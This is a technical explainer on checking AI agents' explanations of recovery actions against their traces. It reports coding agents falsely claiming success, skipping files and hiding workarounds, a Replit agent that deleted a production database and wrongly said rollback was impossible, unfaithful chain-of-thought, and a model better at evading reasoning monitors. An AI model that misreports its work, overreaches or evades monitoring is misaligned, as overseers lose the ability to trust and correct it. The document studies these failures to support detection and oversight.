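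Restricting the writer to the report doesn't correct mistakes in the report. When the researchers gave the same restricted writer reports from a single prompt, raters found 90% of its explanations acceptably faithful to those reports but only 55% acceptable overall. With the framework's own reports, 97% were acceptable. A log should therefore store the structured report alongside the text, so a reader can tell whether an error came from the analysis or the wording.

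Models were unreliable replacements for the human raters. When a language model and the human raters assessed the same direct explanations, the model approved of the overall quality of 83% of them, while the humans approved of 22%. The model did better on faithfulness when it could compare an explanation with the framework's report, and it identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful.

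All these tasks involved answering questions with tools such as web search, a calculator and a document reader. None required an agent to repair a running service, where the state keeps changing and other processes may intervene. The framework also doesn't check whether the agent's answer is correct, and it can't explain anything the trace omits, such as the new connection limit in the payments incident.

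### Citing past performance

*HCI-EDM* (Human-Centered Interpretability via Evaluation-Driven Memory) describes a system that explains an action by pointing to earlier cases in which a similar action worked. The reader gets a track record to check rather than the agent's reasons.

The system depends on a memory of past episodes, each with a score for planning efficiency and a score from 1 to 5 for how completely its trace allows someone to check it. The memory keeps an episode only if it scores at least 0.8 for efficiency and at least 4.0 for completeness. (The preprint defines efficiency as the number of actions taken divided by the optimal number. That would reward wasted steps, so it presumably means the reverse.)

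An explanation begins when efficiency drops by more than 0.2, the agent switches to recovery mode, the agent does something unexpected, or a person asks. The system then works as follows:

1. It turns the current situation into a list of numbers, **u**, and compares it with the list for each stored episode, **v**, by cosine similarity: **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖). The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two situations are.
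2. It keeps episodes with a similarity of at least 0.87 that also meet both quality thresholds, and usually selects the best three.
3. It puts their identifiers and scores into a fixed template.
4. A language model turns the template into at most 85 words, and a program rejects the text if any number differs from the stored record.

If no episode qualifies, the system has to state that no certified precedent exists and recommend human oversight, which happened in 14 of the 120 test episodes. It may not lower its thresholds or make up a reason.

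For the payments rollback, the system might cite three earlier releases that the agent rolled back successfully. An engineer could look up all three, but those successes wouldn't show that version 41 caused the errors this time. A shortage of database connections can produce similar readings to a faulty release, so the two situations could pass the similarity test. The preprint acknowledges that impressive figures may lead people to trust the agent too much when circumstances have changed, and that the system can't detect such a change.

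A memory that keeps only successful recoveries can also make explanations misleading. Suppose the agent has rolled back ten releases and six of those rollbacks worked. An explanation could accurately cite three of the successes without mentioning the four failures, and the reader would overestimate how often rollbacks work. The memory needs to store failures too, so that explanations can report the number of attempts as well as successes.

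The wording can also overstate the link between a precedent and a decision. One template begins "Reusing proven strategy from Episode", which implies that the earlier case guided the agent. But the system searches for precedents after the event that triggers the explanation, so it may find a case that played no part in the decision. A safer wording would be "A similar action worked in Episode 204".

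The test used simulated delivery planning with faults such as a failed routing service or an overloaded vehicle. It compared *HCI-EDM* with an agent that explained itself through its chain of thought.

| Measure | Chain of thought | *HCI-EDM* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 4.62 |
| Time to understand the explanation | 42.3 s | 20.7 s |
| Explanations that a reader could verify | 43% | 91% |
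| Correlation between trust and the agent's success | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Episodes in which the overseer recommended intervening | 23% | 8% |

The study used programs instead of people as overseers. The programs followed rules from earlier research on trust, and one rule gave more trust to explanations containing quantitative evidence. *HCI-EDM* cites figures by design, so its higher trust score largely follows from the rules. The reading times are equally weak evidence about engineers. The share of verifiable explanations is more informative because it depends on whether an explanation cites a stored record, but it doesn't show that the record was relevant.

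The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its results have no separate row for the template that explains recovery from a tool failure, the template closest to the payments rollback. According to the preprint, errors or tampering in the memory would produce false explanations that look verifiable.

### Cost, coverage and honest claims

| Method | Main cost | Coverage | What it can honestly claim |
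|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | Experts build and update the model. A learned policy needs long training or a simulator | Behaviour that follows known rules, or a policy that software can query | "This condition triggered the action", if the same rules run the system |
| Self-report | At most one extra model call | Any action | "The agent gave this reason at this time" |
| Writer working from the trace | Model calls for every step, plus software to convert and check the trace | Anything the trace contains | "The trace does, or does not, support this" |
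| Past performance | Scoring and storing every episode | Situations with a good precedent, which was 106 of 120 in the simulation | "Similar actions have worked before" |

A self-report is available for every action partly because a model can write one without evidence, so wide coverage isn't always an advantage. By contrast, an engineer can tell where to look next from a missing precedent or a "Genuine Gap" label.

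Each method works best for different fields of a log entry. The alarm and the permission check run on fixed rules, so a decision model can fill in the trigger and the authority. A writer working from the trace can best list the evidence consulted, the verification and many of the remaining unknowns. The agent has to supply its own diagnosis and rejected options, preferably before it acts. Past results can support the expected effect if they include the failures.

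The permission rule and a short self-report can be ready before the rollback runs. Analyzing the trace takes many model calls, so it can wait until the service has recovered.

The combined text should show where each statement came from. For the payments rollback, with an invented history of earlier cases, it could read:

In one example explanation, the permission check records that Rule 7 allowed the rollback because version 41 was 13 minutes old. At 02:18, the agent wrote that a bug in version 41 was the likely cause. The trace shows that the agent read the service metrics and deployment history but did not query the database, and that the error rate was 0.3% at 02:27. The explanation also includes earlier cases, in which six of ten similar rollbacks brought errors below 1% within ten minutes.

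An engineer can see at once that only the agent's statement blames version 41. The earlier cases make the rollback reasonable, since it needed only a 20% chance of success to be worth trying, but they are not evidence of a bug.

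## Checking the explanation against the record

To find out whether an explanation describes the agent's actions accurately, someone has to compare it with the trace, because naming the source of each statement doesn't show this. The comparison tests trace faithfulness, and it works on any finished explanation, whether a person, a program or the agent wrote it.

### A check in four steps

1. Split the explanation into single claims. "I rolled back version 41 and fixed the fault" contains two.
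2. Sort the claims by type. An action claim states that the agent did something, a non-action claim that it left something alone, and an outcome claim that a certain result now holds.
3. Find the trace entry that supports each claim. If there isn't one, mark the claim as unsupported.
4. List the important actions in the trace that no claim mentions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses these three types of claim in a study of coding agents. Each type needs different evidence. An action claim needs the command and a result showing that it ran. A non-action claim holds if no entry involves the thing the agent says it left alone, provided the recorder covers every tool the agent could have used.

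A claim about an action's outcome needs an entry in the record showing that the outcome was tested after the action. Under the rules in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, querying the live service counts as a test. Commands the agent ran earlier to understand the system don't count, and neither does a statement that the result "looks correct".

A program can check part of an explanation against the record. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a type of evidence and its location. The program compares exact values, such as error rates, with the stored values. A separate model call, given only the claim and the cited passage, judges claims that need interpretation. If the program can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim, as in the paper's example of an agent that claims to have emailed a report.

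Someone should decide in advance what counts as important in the last step. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the evidence behind agent evaluations, likewise relies on a set of records defined beforehand, so that a missing one is visible. For recovery actions, the list of important events could include every change to a running system, every refused or failed command, and every irreversible command.

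Suppose the payments agent had reported:

> I checked the service metrics and the deployment history, then rolled the service back to version 40. I made no other changes. The error rate is back to normal. The rollback fixed the fault.

| Claim | Type | Evidence in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the metrics and deployment history | Action | Metrics queries 1–3, deployment query 1 | Supported |
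| Rolled back to version 40 | Action | Rollback command at 02:19 and its result | Supported |
| Made no other changes | Non-action | No other command that changes anything | Supported, if the recorder covers every tool |
| Error rate is back to normal | Outcome | Metrics query 4, 0.3% at 02:27 | Supported |
| The rollback fixed the fault | Outcome | No test of the cause | Unsupported |

The last claim may be true, but the agent never tested it. An accurate report would have ended, "The error rate fell to 0.3% after the rollback. I have not tested the cause."

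A reader could also easily take "I made no other changes" to mean that nothing else changed that night. The statement is true of the agent, but another process had raised the connection limit at 02:22.

No important action is missing from this report. But suppose the policy check had refused a first rollback command and the agent had then used a different tool to get the same result. All five verdicts would stay the same, and only the fourth step would reveal the refusal. Even that step can't list the database query, because the agent never made it. Finding an investigation the agent skipped requires a list of what it should have done, such as the requirements behind Vineis and colleagues' mismatch labels.

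### A false claim about rollback

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's account, in which the agent called rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database, but "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

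A program could have checked two claims in the agent's account. "I destroyed all versions" is an action claim, so the trace should contain the commands that deleted them. "Rollback is impossible" is an outcome claim, so the evidence would be a failed rollback attempt, an empty list of restore points, or a documented limit. If the trace had none of this evidence, the check would have marked both claims as unsupported before Lemkin had to decide what to do next.

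The product's documentation would have given another reason for doubt. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes". But according to the same passage, rollback affects the development environment, and the deleted data was in production. The description therefore couldn't settle the question, but listing the available restore points might have.

Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Someone checking the record doesn't need to establish which. Either way, a false claim that damage is permanent can do further harm, because people may give up on repairing it or may overwrite data they could have saved.

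### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with agents in their own projects. A language model extracted 20,641 claims from the final reports. Of these, 62.7% were action claims, 32.0% were outcome claims and 5.3% were non-action claims.

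Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. For a log *L* and a report *R*,

Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (number of actions in *L* that a claim in *R* matches) / |*L*|,

where |*L*| is the number of actions in the log. Across the 5,115 sessions with both records, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

Omission scores are high largely because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match at most one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions must have an omission score of at least 0.93. The median score was 0.949. A high score is therefore normal for a summary and doesn't show that the agent hid anything. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference too small to serve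 as a warning sign.

The researchers also asked a language model to use each report to reconstruct the types of action in the log. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that the model listed. The mean over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Length limits this score too, since a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 would score 0.13.

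It matters more whether a reader needs to know about the missing actions. Only 1,148 of the tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so a report could mention all of them without becoming much longer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested what readers can learn from agents' reports. They wrote questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failures, decisions and remaining risks, and had a language model answer them. The model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record and 52.0% from the agent's reports alone. In one case, the agent had found that a password change could cause a server error for some users, but its reports didn't explain when this would happen.

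For 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the full record still gave an advantage of 34.8 percentage points. A successful repair therefore doesn't mean the report is complete enough for the next person to work from.

When Xu and colleagues added brief mentions of missing events to reports that lacked detail, the share of correct answers stayed about the same. Adding the supporting evidence raised it by 18.9 points compared with a mention alone, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence. The list of unmentioned actions should therefore link to the trace entries and include the details a reader needs, such as the command that failed and the error.

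### When the agent leaves its plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. They converted the plan, the log and the report into sequences of actions, each labelled as read, write, execute, network, orchestrate or other. "Orchestrate" covers managing task lists and other agents.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. For a plan *P* and a log *L*,

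Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|,

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. Divergence is 0 if the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 if it contains none of it.

Repair, in this study, has nothing to do with fixing a fault. It measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

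Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan. Suppose that on another night the payments agent plans to edit a settings file but finds it locked, and restarts the service instead:

| Record | Steps | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit them, run a test | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Read the settings, restart the service, read its status, run the test | Read, execute, read, execute |
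| Report | "I edited the settings and ran the test." | Write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, execute", so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both of the report's steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Only the test run matches a claim, so omission is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The report omits the restart, which is the recovery action.

In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.357. Divergence didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so it wasn't a sign of bad work. Median repair was zero in the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But in a regression, an increase in divergence from 0 to 1 went with an increase in repair of 0.771 (the coefficient *b*). Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences reduced this only to 0.731.

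Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it must match the report at least as well as the plan does, and repair can't be positive. More generally,

Rep ≤ Div × |*P*| / |*R*|.

Higher divergence leaves more room for repair, whatever the agent writes. Adjusting for length doesn't remove this effect. Comparing the real reports with randomly generated ones would show how much of the rise comes from the agents' writing.

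If the remaining effect is real, it matters particularly for recovery, because an agent that meets an error often has to abandon its plan. A report that drifts back towards the plan would describe the repair the agent intended instead of the workaround it used. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't separate recovery actions from other departures from a plan, such as those that happen when a user changes a request or the code differs from what the agent expected.

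A report with a positive repair score isn't necessarily false, because it can list real actions in the planned order. The finding is a reason to check reports most carefully where the log departs from the plan, but it doesn't show how often recovery reports are wrong.

### How often reports misstate the work

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. Agents typically claimed that a test, upload or deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

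That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers didn't notice or mention. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99%. It fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, but an agent that repairs a service at 02:19 may have nobody there to object.

The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems fell. But Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise when they examined agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Command-line agents had more of these episodes and made up more of the later data, which may explain much of the increase.

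Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports and checked their claims against the earlier records instead of relying on complaints. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). The reports came from SWE-chat, which also supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions and all of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, so the three studies don't independently confirm one another.

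Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. Another 7.4% presented an unproven cause as established, as a claim like "the rollback fixed the fault" would.

One of their cases shows how a real test can support a false claim. An agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but on the old version, because the new one hadn't started yet. A recovery agent could make the same mistake after a rollback. The third step in checking an explanation should therefore confirm that each test ran on the right version and after the change.

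An agent's claim to have checked everything also needs to be compared with the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Comparing the list of requested files with the files the agent opened would reveal which ones it skipped.

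The same paper cites an experiment with faulty tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but believable value. A record check would miss many of these wrong values. If a monitoring tool wrongly returns an error rate of 0.3%, that number will appear in both the agent's report and the trace, and only a second source of readings can show that it is wrong.

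### Using a language model as the checker

Simple rules can match a claim that names a file or command, but many claims need interpretation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used rules for 45.2% of their verdicts and a language model for 52.8%. To test the model, they checked 99 of the claims it had judged by hand against the logs, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
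|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on about 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185.

This is too low for the model to replace a person. Its errors mostly favoured the agent, since it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected. Its rejections were more useful, since the person agreed with 26 of the 33, but with only 29 of its 66 acceptances. An operator could treat a rejection from such a model as a reason to investigate, but an acceptance isn't proof that a claim is true. The rates may differ for other claims, because the researchers balanced the sample across the model's verdicts.

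People also found the judgments hard. In an earlier round that allowed "partly supported" as an answer, 77% of the judgments were in that category. Splitting explanations into smaller claims might reduce the problem, since one part of a two-part claim can be true when the other is false.

Because of the failed test, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from the model's finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They still rely on the omission result, since a model that matched actions too readily would make reports look more complete than they were. The other step they tested by hand, extracting plans from text, scored better, with an F1 of 0.814.

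A better procedure can make automated checking much more accurate. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify each claim, compare it with the records and return the evidence for its verdict. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim the team had found earlier. Using 2,356 claims from 409 reports, they compared FaithDetector with the same model given a single plain request to find unfaithful claims.

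| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Plain request | 59.71% | 78.75% |

Since both methods used the same model, the improvement came from the procedure. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

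One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file. That standard may be too strict for routine coding, but after a rollback it would be reasonable to require proof that version 40 was running.

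### Tools that link claims to evidence

Some tools help a person match an explanation to the record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's session into a graph that connects claims to actions, files and tests. A `supports` link joins evidence to a claim, and a `checked_by` link joins a change to the test used to check it. A reader can start from the claim that a repair worked and follow the links back to the original records.

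In one example from Kim and colleagues, an agent added a function to a software library and tested it, then added protection against missing data and tested that separately. The final report mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. A language model infers the graph's links, and Kim and colleagues warn that these may be incomplete or wrong. They present two case studies but no measure of accuracy.

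*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) addresses the length of traces. In 96 web tasks, only about a quarter of an agent's steps contained evidence for its answer. HANSEL finds the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. But its definition of evidence excludes failed attempts and repeated retries, which are often the steps that explain a recovery. An operator would have to change that definition before using the method for an explanation log.

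Other designs have the agent provide the links as it writes. In Yu, Jia and colleagues' *TRACER* (2026), the agent attaches to each sentence of its answer the tool call behind it, the relevant part of the result, and a label saying whether the sentence quotes the result, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker then tests whether the tool call exists, whether the cited content is genuine and whether it supports the sentence. During training, an answer with even one invalid link earns no reward.

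*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) runs new checks on the finished work. It extracts claims, works out what would have to be true for each to hold, and stores the results with any unresolved questions. For a recovery, the checks could include querying the service again, although the service may have changed since the agent acted.

| Tool | Tested on | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 2,356 claims from coding reports | Found 86.98% of unfaithful claims, with 90.93% of alarms correct |
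| LEDGER | Two case studies | None reported |
| HANSEL | 96 web tasks | Found 86.3% of evidence pages, with 80.2% of its selections correct |
| TRACER | Questions about images | 93.61% traceability accuracy and an F1 score of 90.5% for its links |
| *Agent-as-a-Verifier* | 445 traces of command-line tasks | More accurate than the best competing model-based verifier tested |

These figures measure different things, so they aren't a basis for ranking the tools, and none comes from agents repairing live services. They also don't measure whether the agent's conclusion was right. TRACER's final answers were correct only 78.23% of the time, well below its traceability score, so an answer can cite real evidence and still be wrong.

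## Testing whether the stated reason drove the decision

An explanation can match the trace and still give the wrong reason. The payments agent cited the recent release of version 41, but it may have rolled back only because its instructions list rollback first.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) reports a case in which a model's stated reason was inconsistent with its choices. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. The model let it continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the stated principle would have required the same choice both times. Either the victims' sex affected the decision or the model's answers vary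 at random, and one answer to each version isn't enough to tell which.

An explanation is causally faithful if the reasons it gives match the factors that produced the decision. The trace alone can't establish this, so someone has to change an input and see whether the action changes.

### The rerun test

If the agent rolled back because of the recent release, changing the release time should change the decision. Changing something the explanation doesn't mention should make no difference. A developer can test both predictions as follows:

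1. List the factors the explanation cites, and some others that could have mattered.
2. Restore the agent's stored context to a point before it wrote down its reasons. Replace its tools with stand-ins that return the stored results and can't reach the live service.
3. Run the agent many times with nothing changed. These runs are the control group.
4. Change one cited factor and run the agent the same number of times.
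5. Undo that change, alter one uncited factor and run the agent again.

If *p*₀ is the chance of a rollback in the control group and *p*_f is the chance after changing factor *f*, the effect of *f* is

Δ_f = *p*₀ − *p*_f.

For a faithful explanation, Δ is large for the cited factors and close to zero for the rest.

The starting point matters because the agent reads its own earlier text. At 02:18 it wrote that errors began eight minutes after version 41 went live. If that note stayed in the context, the agent would still see the original release time after the developer changed it elsewhere. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a similar test for single steps of an agent's reasoning. The test replaces step *k* with a contradictory one, written do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), and regenerates all later steps.

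In the payments rollback, the agent cited the timing of the release. The developer changes the release time from 02:06 to 02:16, two minutes after the errors appeared, so version 41 can't have caused them. The release is still less than an hour old, so the agent has permission to roll it back. If the developer had made the release three days old instead, the agent would also have lost that permission, and the developer couldn't have told which change affected its decision.

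The uncited factor is the order of remedies in the agent's instructions. The developer puts restart first instead of rollback. These are invented results for 20 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Rollbacks in 20 runs | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 14 (70%) | – |
| Release moved to 02:16 | 12 (60%) | 10 points fewer |
| Restart listed first | 3 (15%) | 55 points fewer |

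The agent chose something other than a rollback in six of the 20 unchanged runs. So if the developer had changed the release time and run the agent only once, a restart would have been very weak evidence that the release time drove the decision.

Random variation also limits what the full test can show. The standard error of the difference between the first two rows is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15,

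or 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so moving the release could have reduced rollbacks by as much as 39 points or increased them by as much as 19. For the order of the instructions, the interval runs from about 30 to 80 points fewer.

The developer can conclude that the order of the instructions affected the decision and that the explanation didn't mention it. The release time had no clear effect in 20 runs, but it may still have played a part. With 20 runs per condition, the developer would detect a fall from 70% to 30% about four times in five. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% as reliably would take about 350 runs per condition.

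### What a rerun leaves open

A genuine reason can fail the test if the agent had another reason to do the same thing. Suppose either the recent release or the order of the instructions would have been enough for a rollback. If the test changes only one, the agent still rolls back because of the other. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments that edited a model's intermediate results. Whether the final answer followed the edit depended partly on whether the original input offered another way to reach an answer. To address this, the test needs another condition that changes both factors at once.

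The test also covers only the factors that someone thinks to change. An agent's context may contain thousands of details, and any of them could have affected the decision. Good candidates for testing include the order of the instructions, worked examples in the prompt, and past incidents retrieved from memory, because all of these can influence an agent without the agent mentioning them.

A simpler variation is to hide the cited evidence. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), masking the evidence that an agent had adopted made its decisions significantly worse across 77 cases, which suggests that the agent used it. But a missing deployment history might itself make the payments agent more cautious, so substituting a plausible alternative history is a cleaner test.

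Reruns also measure what the agent tends to do, which differs slightly from what it would have done in the original incident. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this difference for agents that control wireless networks. Its method uses what happened to infer the chance events behind it, then produces a set of counterfactual outcomes that contains the true one with high probability. The method clearly outperformed simple re-execution, but it needs a calibration phase beforehand, so an operator couldn't improvise it after a single incident.

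### Testing the written reasoning

A log may store an agent's chain of thought as the reason for its action. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether such text reflects what drove a model's answer. Turpin and colleagues changed questions in ways that swayed a model's answers and found that its reasoning didn't mention the change. Lanham and colleagues measured how far the written reasoning determined the answer that followed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave reasoning models hidden hints and checked whether the models reported using them.

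Hint tests work only when a model falls for the hint, which Mayne and colleagues describe as increasingly uncommon. A newer model may therefore give a tester few cases to examine, even if its explanations are no more faithful. Hints also detect only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three kinds to the tests that can reveal them:

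| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons to fit | Add a cue that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model benefits from the computing it does while writing, but the words don't describe that computing | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether performance falls |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning and check whether performance falls |

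Evidence from inside models confirms that they can choose an answer before writing the reasoning for it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple classifier could read a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered those activations to favour a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer. It then sometimes invented false premises to support the new answer, or gave true premises that didn't support it.

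*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the output of 16 models. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning relied on their steps more. An unnecessary sentence can still be true, since the model may get the same information from the question or a neighbouring sentence. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school-level maths problems, which may require little written reasoning from a capable model.

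Written reasoning can strongly affect an agent's actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that moved log files, some of them locked. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, then gave the agent the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither model moved a locked file when the reasoning matched the history. In these cases, the reasoning changed what the two small models did even though the history contradicted it.

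#### Do explanations predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues took a different approach that doesn't depend on tricking the model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and recorded each answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

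NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without),

where Acc is the accuracy of the predictions and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it delivers 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. But all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, and in about 7% for the leading models.

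Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, but this randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. The researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would give a score of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

The models' own explanations were also more predictive than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions, but it also means that most of the predictive value came from information an outside model could supply. All the questions had two possible answers, and nobody has run this test on agents that repair services.

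#### Less monitorable models

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability across most output lengths.

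OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. An ordinary recovery agent has no such instruction. OpenAI also says that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models but considers its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less of it in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so an operator can't compare their models' faithfulness. An operator who switches models should repeat the rerun tests instead of assuming that the old results still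 hold.

### MCAIR: reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activations may provide separate evidence when its text is unreliable. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to detect reports that falsely claim success. This method checks whether a report matches the work. It doesn't check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, so it can only supplement the rerun test.

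They call the problem completion unfaithfulness and define it with two yes-or-no judgments. For an instruction *x*, a trace τ and a report *R*, φ_exec(*x*, τ) is 1 if the trace supports that the agent completed the task as required. φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that it did. Completion unfaithfulness occurs when

φ_exec(*x*, τ) < φ_report(*x*, *R*),

which means that the agent didn't complete the task but reported that it had. An agent that can't open a required file and uses another source is unfaithful if it hides the substitution and faithful if it discloses it. The definition therefore covers undisclosed workarounds, which are a common form of recovery action.

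At every step, MCAIR takes the activations from one layer of the model, at the last piece of text the model reads before it responds. It joins the activations from the first step, a weighted average of those from the last few steps, and those from the current step. A simple statistical classifier, called a probe, converts them into a risk score between 0 and 1.

If the score exceeds 0.5 while the agent is working, the software interrupts the task and asks the agent whether it obtained the required evidence, which tools failed and whether it used a substitute. The software also scores the final report. If the risk is high, it asks the agent to revise the report up to twice, using only what the trace supports.

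The researchers trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs by three open models, of which 940 were unfaithful. They measured it by AUC, the chance that it gives a random unfaithful run a higher score than a random faithful one. The probe's AUC was 0.91 to 0.93, while the best language-model judge reached 0.83 to 0.84. They then tested the corrections on tasks that the agents couldn't complete. The figures are the percentages of runs with unfaithful reports:

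| Instructions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with MCAIR | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 80.9 | 19.7 | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Report any limitations | 33.1 | 9.8 | 37.7 | 14.0 |

On average, the rate fell from 56.9% to 16.3%. Asking the agent to report its limitations achieved a large part of this reduction by itself and takes an operator almost no effort. It is also the only one of these measures that most operators of commercial models can use, because MCAIR needs internal activations that providers rarely share.

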